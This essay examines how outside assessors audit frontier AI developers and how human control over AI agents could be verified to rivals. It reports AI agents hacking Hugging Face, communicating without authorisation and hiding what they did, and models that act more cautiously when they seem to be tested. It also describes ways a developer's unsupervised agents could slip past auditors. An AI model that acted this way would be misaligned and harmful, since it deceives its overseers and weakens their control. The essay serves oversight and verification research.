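Donors pay for some of this work and AI companies pay for the rest. An assessor that depends on fees has few potential clients. The United States has roughly five frontier developers, so an assessor that worked only for them would get at least 20% of its fees from its largest client, above the 15% threshold in the accountants' ethics code. Many of the people qualified to assess AI own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would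 let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them, because a stricter rule might leave too few experts.

METR avoids part of the problem by relying on donations and declining payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It still needs the companies' permission to see anything that isn't public. Brundage and colleagues consider this dependence on goodwill itself a conflict of interest, because a company may deny an assessor access to its next model if the assessor publishes an embarrassing finding.

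The earlier inequality, in which an assessor gains by staying silent if V > p × L, therefore applies even to one that charges nothing, with V as the value of future access. If a nonprofit studies the unreleased models of three developers and one of them shuts it out, it loses a third of its material and perhaps the staff who joined to work on it. But a nonprofit known for independence could lose its donors if it hid a serious problem. Donors who worry about AI might even reward alarming findings, which gives developers a reason to suspect the nonprofit of bias against them.

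### What assessors get to see

An assessor with "black-box" access can send questions to a model and read the answers, much as a customer can. "Grey-box" access also lets the assessor see some intermediate steps, such as the reasoning the model writes before it answers. "White-box" access lets the assessor examine the model's internal workings, including its weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Assessors may also need things outside the model, such as source code, training data, incident reports and interviews with staff.

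The difference matters if an assessor wants to know why a model behaved well. Suppose a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in all 500 of an assessor's tests. With black-box access, the assessor sees only the refusals. With access to the model's reasoning and training data, the assessor might find that it refused because it had identified the questions as a test, or that its training data contained the same questions with the right answers.

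At the end of 2025 most assessors had only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues. They typically had a few weeks for an assessment, sometimes only days. Some developers changed a model during the assessment, which invalidated earlier results, and outsiders often couldn't tell when a company had substituted a cheaper version. Companies often declined to promise not to train on the assessors' questions, and such training could spoil the questions for later use.

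Developers and assessors negotiated their contracts privately, including the terms on what the assessor could examine and publish. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors. Most assessments covered the models themselves, and Brundage and colleagues knew of none that covered a frontier developer's safety culture. An audit that left out company culture would have missed much of what went wrong at Enron, where the approval sheets existed but hardly anybody looked at them.

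One of the better examples came in 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. METR saw an unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Companies that want to keep secrets can use this arrangement more widely, since readers who can't see a hidden passage can at least learn that an outsider has seen it.

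### The Hugging Face review

In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked the software company Hugging Face. Agents are AI systems that can carry out tasks on their own for long periods. Over the summer OpenAI's agents also communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

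OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine its internal records of the attack. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read the magazine's criticism with some care, though the number of days is easy to check.

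The three researchers had far more material than they could read in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team described its investigation as brief.

The review was still useful because it showed the public how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. Those findings must have been unwelcome to OpenAI, so the review looks nothing like a captured audit. Its weakness was in finding incidents, because six days were enough to describe one that was already known but hardly enough to discover one that nobody had noticed.

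### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI developers slow down and let outsiders confirm that they had. He offered to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, said the same day that OpenAI would follow.

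Permanent access would fix some of the faults in the Hugging Face review. An evaluator who is there all year can learn how the company works, follow a training run from the start and notice things that nobody thought to report.

But an embedded evaluator may also become too friendly with the people they evaluate. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a desk and a badge go out for drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The American inspectors at Votkinsk made friends there too, but measuring trucks leaves much less room for charitable interpretation than judging whether an AI company takes warnings seriously.

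Chiodo also objected to the right to redact, and Edwards expected companies to redact for political and commercial reasons. Anthropic's rule against removing unfavourable findings helps only if somebody can enforce it. A finding that a safeguard fails may reveal how the safeguard works, so the same sentence could be both embarrassing and legitimately secret. If Anthropic decides whether to remove it, the rule depends on Anthropic's good faith. An arbitrator who could read the passage would offer better protection.

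Working from inside a company may even change the test results. In August Transluce, another nonprofit assessor, reported that leading models behave differently on the same tasks depending on who appears to be using them. They gave somewhat more cautious answers to users who seemed to work at an AI company. The average effect was small, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user. Chiodo would therefore sample a model's behaviour in ordinary use. Steinhardt doubts this is enough, because it can't reveal new problems before they happen.

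### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face review, and Balesni had worked on the investigation. Wang had campaigned for developers to slow down.

Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI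 had fired her for accessing an executive's e-mail. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their open letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

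Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received it in writing. An AI company has secrets worth protecting, and its employees can't share whatever they like with an auditor. But the dismissals, which included METR's main contact, could discourage other staff from talking to assessors even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Some of Boeing's authorized representatives were similarly afraid to report pressure, and their fear mattered whether or not Boeing would have punished them.

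The three also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR the following month, though on narrower terms than METR had asked for.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI said the four organizations would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the task. These include source code, training data, versions of models saved during training, and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

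| Assessor | Task | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information |
| METR | Assess the behaviour and monitoring of models, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
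| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training and help fix unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish |

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Mother Jones is the main source for the limits, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the source for the length of the Transluce assignment.

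These terms give the assessors more than they had a year earlier, when many would have been pleased to see a model's reasoning at all, but less than Altman had promised. He had spoken of "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but thinks OpenAI may be retreating from Altman's pledge.

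OpenAI's control over whom the assessors meet is probably more damaging than the short assignments. Apollo can ask for a longer stay if it runs out of time, but it may never learn about an engineer OpenAI left off the list. Chiodo had stressed that auditors need access to people more than to documents. OpenAI's assessors have weaker rights to interview staff than those the PCAOB's inspectors won from China in 2022.

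OpenAI can give respectable reasons for some limits. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and a rival or a hostile state would pay a great deal for its training methods. The assessors also may not need everything, since a six-week study of OpenAI's tests doesn't require its commercial plans. But outside readers need to know how often OpenAI refused a request and why. If Apollo's report listed the refusals, readers could judge whether the limits had hindered the assessment.

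The four assessments also differ in kind, although OpenAI announced them together. Apollo, METR and Transluce will mostly examine what OpenAI has done. Goodfire will help OpenAI improve its models while they are still in training, which is closer to consulting than to auditing. This help may improve safety more than another report would. But if Goodfire later judged the same models, it would be reviewing its own work, as TÜV SÜD did at the Brumadinho dam.

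OpenAI also published protocols for these assessments. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The public terms improve on the confidential contracts of 2025, but OpenAI still chose the assessors and can decide whether to invite them back.

California sued OpenAI in the same month. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. No court has tested that claim yet. A lawsuit could eventually reveal documents that an invited assessor never sees, because a court can order a company to produce them.

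### The White House accord

OpenAI says its assessments also support a promise it made to the American government. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and has four layers:

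1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. The company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

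The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes these clauses at length. The layers resemble the internal controls, internal audit, outside auditor and audit committee that listed companies use for their accounts, all of which Enron had.

The accord lets each company choose its own assessor and does not require it to publish the results. The government will not appoint an auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards and best practices themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves".

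The accord also fails to define independence. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells this kind of assurance, pointed out that it sets no qualifications for assessors and no rules on conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm could design a developer's controls and then approve them, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act largely stopped financial auditors from doing. Desai would profit from rules that favour accredited firms like hers, but anyone can see the gap in the accord.

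Another weakness in the wording is that the outside auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer's policy is to have a person review 1% of what its agents do. If the auditor confirms that this happens, it can truthfully give a favourable report even if a safe system would need 20%. In financial auditing terms, the accord has the auditor check the operation of the controls and leaves their design to the company.

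The signatories conceded that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, a company that breaks its promise mainly risks harming its reputation and displeasing the president.

### State laws and the European code

Three American states passed laws on AI audits in 2026. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* summarises them. The advocacy group advised on the Illinois bill and supported audit legislation elsewhere, so it has an interest in presenting the laws as important.

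Illinois went furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The act sets rules on what the auditor can see, how long records must be kept and what must be made public. Developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and update it annually. The plan gives an auditor specific commitments to check, which the White House accord doesn't. But the developer writes the plan and could make it vague enough to satisfy easily. The developer must also arrange its own audit, much as companies do in ordinary audits, which leaves room for opinion shopping.

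California began by regulating auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene interested parties to write standards for auditing organisations. Virginia's HB 797 only calls for a commission to recommend a licensing system, so the legislature may consider a bill early in 2027.

A register lets a state exclude plainly unqualified auditors and remove those who cheat, but it doesn't show that an auditor's work is good. BF Borgers was on the PCAOB's register. California would need inspectors to read the auditors' files, or repeat some of their tests, before a relying party could infer much from registration. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body modelled on the PCAOB for this purpose.

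The Transparency Coalition also argues that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as Enron destroyed Andersen, but EY's survival after Wirecard makes that threat less convincing.

The European Union relies on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company that complies with it is presumed to be obeying the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models before release and during use, unless they can't find qualified evaluators. There are only a few hundred specialists in the world, so that exception could cover many cases. It also gives developers little reason to help the field grow. By January 2026 many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not, according to Brundage and colleagues.

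| Arrangement | Force | Who chooses the assessor | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge | Voluntary | Anthropic | Evaluators publish, with some redactions |
| OpenAI's pilot | Contracts | OpenAI | Assessors publish under agreed protocols |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company | They go to a committee of the board |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | The developer arranges the audit | The law sets rules for publication |
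| EU code of practice | Voluntary, with legal benefits | The developer, if it finds someone qualified | They support the developer's case that it complies |

All of these arrangements leave the choice of assessor with the developer, whereas the Gujarat experiment took that choice away from factories. Illinois comes closest to removing a developer's power to refuse an audit, but the developer still chooses who performs it.

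### Government testing

A government agency doesn't need an AI company's fees, so it could avoid much of this problem. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their new models before release (The Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*, 2026). CAISI, which does the testing, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

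These agreements are voluntary too, so CAISI depends on companies' goodwill much as METR does. It concentrates on threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* concludes that CAISI's tests may be rigorous but are not independent of the industry. The article doesn't show that CAISI has softened a finding, and an agency can be on good terms with companies and still test their products properly. But CAISI's jobs as tester and point of contact conflict if the second includes keeping companies willing to cooperate.

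A proposed federal framework would make CAISI's tests compulsory for every frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block a release. Under the framework, private assessors are also expected to grow into an industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines the plan and suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent.

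Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that one institution shouldn't hold all the power over AI oversight. The argument about power is stronger. Britain has already hired more technical staff than METR and Apollo combined, so a government that is willing to pay can find the people. But an agency that both tests models and answers to a president can come under political pressure, and the recent replacement of almost all the PCAOB's members shows how quickly a government can change its overseers.

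CAISI has far fewer resources than its British counterpart. Under the proposed framework, if it didn't finish an evaluation by the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If CAISI fell as far behind as the auditors of English councils did, most new models would reach the public before it had finished testing them.

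## Certifying human control over AI to a rival

The assessors in OpenAI's pilot are checking the company's models, safeguards and safety tests. A rival would also want to know whether people at the company can still stop or change what its AI systems do, and whether they use that power. The rival might be a developer that will slow down only if OpenAI does, or a state that fears another state has handed military decisions to machines.

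### Claims an auditor can test

"Humans remain in control" is too vague to audit, because two honest people could study the same company and disagree about whether it is true. An auditor needs narrower claims. Suppose a developer lets AI agents run experiments and write software on its network, and has human reviewers approve the risky steps. It could make four claims:

| Claim | How an auditor could test it |
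|---|---|
| A person approves every action on an agreed list, such as starting a large training run | Pick actions the agents took and look for the approval of each |
| The engineer on duty can stop any agent within ten minutes, without asking a manager | Call for a stop without warning and time it |
| Reviewers overrule the agents when they should | Slip in requests that break the rules and count how many get through |
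| Reviewers have enough time to judge | Compare the number of requests with the hours worked |

To test approvals, the auditor has to start from the actions. An auditor who starts from the company's file of approvals may find every one properly signed and still miss actions that nobody approved.

An audit of whether people can stop an AI system has to test their authority to do so as well as the technology. An engineer who can halt a training run but expects to lose her job for it has little control. The auditor should therefore ask who has stopped a system before and what happened to them.

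The number of times people overrule a system is hard to interpret on its own. If reviewers approved all 10,000 requests last quarter, the agents may have made only sensible requests, or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. To find out which, the auditor could insert 50 requests that the company's rules forbid. The 10,000 approvals look genuine if reviewers refuse 48 of these, but are weak evidence of real review if they refuse only five. As with the backchecks in Gujarat, this works only if the company doesn't know when the test is coming.

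Arithmetic can show whether reviewers have time to judge the requests they handle. If three reviewers each work eight hours and together handle 2,880 requests in a day, they have an average of 30 seconds for each request. If a careful reading takes five minutes, they can properly judge only 288 requests, a tenth of the total.

A written policy is weak evidence on all of these points. A developer that has quietly dropped human review has good reason to keep the policy, since deleting it would attract attention. Suppose 95% of developers with real human control have a good written policy, and so do 90% of those without it. A rival that sees a 30% chance that a developer has removed human control should lower that estimate only to about 29% after reading the policy. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors also examine release checklists and records of decisions, then interview staff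 in several departments about how they make decisions in practice.

The developer's claims are hardest to verify where they include the words "every" or "any". Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that it is much easier to show that something exists than that it doesn't. The developer can easily demonstrate that an engineer can stop one agent, but it would struggle to prove that there are no agents the engineer can't stop. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of a company's best-behaved system can miss internal tools with wider permissions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it as difficult to verify any property of all the running copies of a model. Its most promising solution is to keep the model's weights at a few monitored sites, with security strong enough to resist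 the developer itself.

Auditors can't yet settle the matter by looking inside the model either. Researchers are trying to translate models' internal workings into concepts people can understand, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that these methods do not yet produce evidence all experts would accept as conclusive.

### Four levels of assurance

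Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI developers partly by how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor assumes | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months testing one system, with a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides on purpose |
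| 2, moderate | Months of testing, with internal records and interviews across departments | The sampled areas are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Secret systems and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years of full access and continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring equipment and collusion between several parties |
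| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with surprise inspections | Well-studied encryption methods are sound | Completely new methods of evasion |

If the company also runs a second group of agents that nobody supervises, a level 1 auditor would probably never hear of them, because it sees only the system the company has offered for testing. A level 2 auditor would check whether reviewers follow the policy in the departments it samples, but the company could keep the second group out of the sample. A level 3 auditor tracks the company's computing power and should notice that some is unaccounted for, unless the company has tampered with the monitoring.

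At level 4, auditors also test the monitoring itself. They destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, arrive without warning, and offer rewards to staff who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect only level 4 to rule out material deception. They think level 3 would expose most concealment, but a very sceptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. A rival state is such a party, and they suggest that verifying cooperation between the United States and China may require level 4.

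They call the top two levels, 3 and 4, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become possible early in 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon. For now they recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. OpenAI's pilot, with its short assignments and restricted interviews, looks closer to levels 1 and 2 than to level 3.

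Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million a year for the top two levels. A state that would otherwise spend €100 million on precautions could easily afford any of these.

### What a clean report is worth

A rival should judge a clean report by how strongly it already suspected a breach and by how often the auditor finds and reports breaches. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has removed human control. The auditor discovers 60% of such breaches, reports half of the ones it discovers, and never raises a false alarm.

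Among 1,000 developers like this one, 300 would have removed human control, and the auditor would expose 90 of them. The other 210 would get clean reports, as would the 700 that had kept human control. So 210 of the 910 clean reports, or 23%, would be wrong. A clean report would therefore lower the rival's estimate of the chance that this developer had removed human control only slightly, from 30% to 23%.

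In symbols, let b be the rival's earlier estimate of the chance of a breach, d the share of breaches the auditor discovers, and r the share of those it reports. The chance of a breach after a clean report is

b(1 − dr) / [b(1 − dr) + (1 − b)]

If the auditor discovers 90% of breaches and reports 95% of those, it exposes 85.5% of them, and the chance of a breach after a clean report falls to about 6%. Improving only one of the two rates helps much less:

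| Breaches discovered | Discovered breaches reported | Chance of a breach after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 23% |
| 90% | 50% | 19% |
| 60% | 95% | 16% |
| 90% | 95% | 6% |

A 6% chance of a breach would satisfy the lender in the earlier example but not the state, which had more at stake and needed the chance to be below 1%. An auditor would have to expose almost 98% of breaches to bring the chance down from 30% to 1%. Two auditors of the better kind could together bring it down to about 0.9%, but only if their mistakes were independent. If the developer has hidden its unsupervised agents in a building that neither auditor knows about, the second clean report adds nothing. A rival would therefore gain more from auditors who use different methods than from several who repeat the same tests.

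The assumption of no false alarms is generous. If the better auditor wrongly accused 10% of honest developers, about one accusation in five would be false. A state that abandoned an agreement over a false accusation could do serious harm too.

A rival would also have to guess how often auditors discover and report a loss of human control, because there is no track record. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) recommend exercises in which people try to evade the checks. Both sides could use these to estimate roughly how often auditors discover a loss of control. It would be harder to estimate how often auditors report one, because an auditor in an exercise has nothing to lose by reporting what it finds.

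### The argument for relying on a report

A rival that drops its precautions because of a clean report is accepting an argument like this:

1. The claims the auditor tested cover what the rival means by human control.
2. The auditor saw enough to discover a breach anywhere in the company.
3. The auditor would have reported any breach it discovered.
4. Nothing important has changed since the audit.
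5. The remaining chance of a breach, multiplied by the damage it would do, is less than the cost of precautions.
6. The rival should therefore rely on the report instead of taking precautions.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them is open to doubt.

**Secrets may leak to the rival.** Harack and colleagues say this fear has helped leave the Biological Weapons Convention without a formal system of checks, because inspectors would have had to learn about civilian biotechnology companies. They are more optimistic about data centres, where a visitor sees little except the building and its equipment. But an auditor of human control needs to know what the AI agents were doing and why people approved it, and that information is far more sensitive.

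They propose that an assessor study the material in a closed facility and send out only a yes or no. The assessor would still remember the material, so they suggest banning assessors from working for any state or leading AI company for some years afterwards. They also consider isolating assessors for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

Software could do part of the audit without retaining any of the data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined ran code on private data from several organisations without revealing the data. A program could similarly calculate how long reviewers spent on each request without showing anybody the requests. Harack thinks the method is ready for commercial models, although Brundage and colleagues note that OpenMined's tests have used only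 small systems outside normal production. Harack is not confident that today's technology would protect state secrets from a determined attack by the United States or China. A program also can't establish whether the records were true when they were made, and cryptographic records would show only that nobody had altered them since.

**Systems change after the audit.** Brundage and colleagues say an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer could remove a human approval step by changing a setting, whereas building a missile factory takes a long time. Suppose the chance of a breach is 6% on the day of a clean report, and the developer has a 2% chance of removing human control in each later month. After six months the chance of a breach is about 17%, so the rival has lost almost half of the reassurance it gained.

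Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse when a company makes an important change, and they want automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest. They concede that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit. For audits of human control, rivals could agree in advance on a list of triggers, such as giving agents new tools or cutting the number of reviewers. The developer would still have to disclose these changes, or the monitoring would have to detect them.

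**There are few capable auditors.** The field has only a few hundred full-time specialists, and Stein and colleagues estimate that a single public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees. They considered audits within one jurisdiction. Audits meant to reassure a foreign rival would also need auditors whom that rival trusts.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI agents could eventually do some of the auditing, since people can wipe an agent's memory, but says it is unclear when agents will be reliable enough. The agents that METR and Redwood used in the Hugging Face review made many mistakes. A rival would also have good reason to ask who built the AI auditor.

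**Each state may protect its own companies.** An American agency that tests an American developer for the American public has some reason to expose problems. When the report is meant for China, the US government may gain as much from a false one as the developer does. Baker and colleagues plan for a case in which a government gets chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users to deceive the other side together. A certificate from CAISI, the American testing body, would therefore do little to reassure the Chinese government, however careful the tests, and the US government would have the same reason to doubt a Chinese agency's certificate.

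This objection counts heavily against current arrangements, because the developer or its government always chooses the assessor. The rival needs some say in who checks, as the United States and the Soviet Union had when they inspected each other's missile plants. A developer or its government could still refuse to cooperate, but Baker and colleagues note that other states could treat a refusal as a sign of a breach, as they do with nuclear inspections.

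### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Researchers have proposed several ways for states to check each other's AI work. Most concern limits on training or computing power, so states would have to adapt them to check human control.

Some proposals bring together people from different countries. Harack and colleagues suggest that technical teams from rival states could jointly design and test verification equipment, as American and Soviet teams did for checks on nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues mention a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. A company or state might talk more freely to neutral interviewers because it would have less reason to suspect them of stealing secrets. But fully independent bodies take longer to set up and lack the intelligence services of a major power.

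States could start interviews and whistleblower programmes fairly soon because these need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work. Interviews fail if the people involved lie well, and whistleblower programmes fail if everyone who knows is loyal. Wasil and colleagues add that a cheat can keep the number of people who know small. That would be easier for a company that had replaced human reviewers with software, since fewer people would be left to notice.

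*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let the United States and China run their own checks alongside a shared technical body. Any member could demand to inspect any site it suspected. Neither country would have to trust a single auditor, but both would have to open their most sensitive buildings to the other. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could abuse such inspection rights by demanding entry for unrelated reasons.

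They propose a neutral data centre as a less intrusive alternative. A third country or an international body would run it, both rivals would monitor it, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Each could have its systems examined there without handing them to the other, although the host country could still seize the building by force. They conclude that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. This gap is serious because rivals may care most about human control of weapons.

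Baker and colleagues would combine interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence with three technical checks: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. If one failed, the others might still catch a violation. They warn that states could probably get around the technical checks until research improves them. Their proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a smaller group of unsupervised agents could escape notice.

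On-site inspections need less new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now but labour-intensive, and adds that inspectors cannot watch a site continuously. The political obstacles may take longer to overcome. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts trial inspections of data centres in the fifth phase of its plan, noting that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its inspection model.

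Chips and sensors might show which model ran and when, but even very good ones can't show whether the person who approved an action had read the request. An inspector could test this by planting forbidden requests among the real ones, but the inspected state would have to let its rival's inspectors send false requests into systems it may depend on for its defence.
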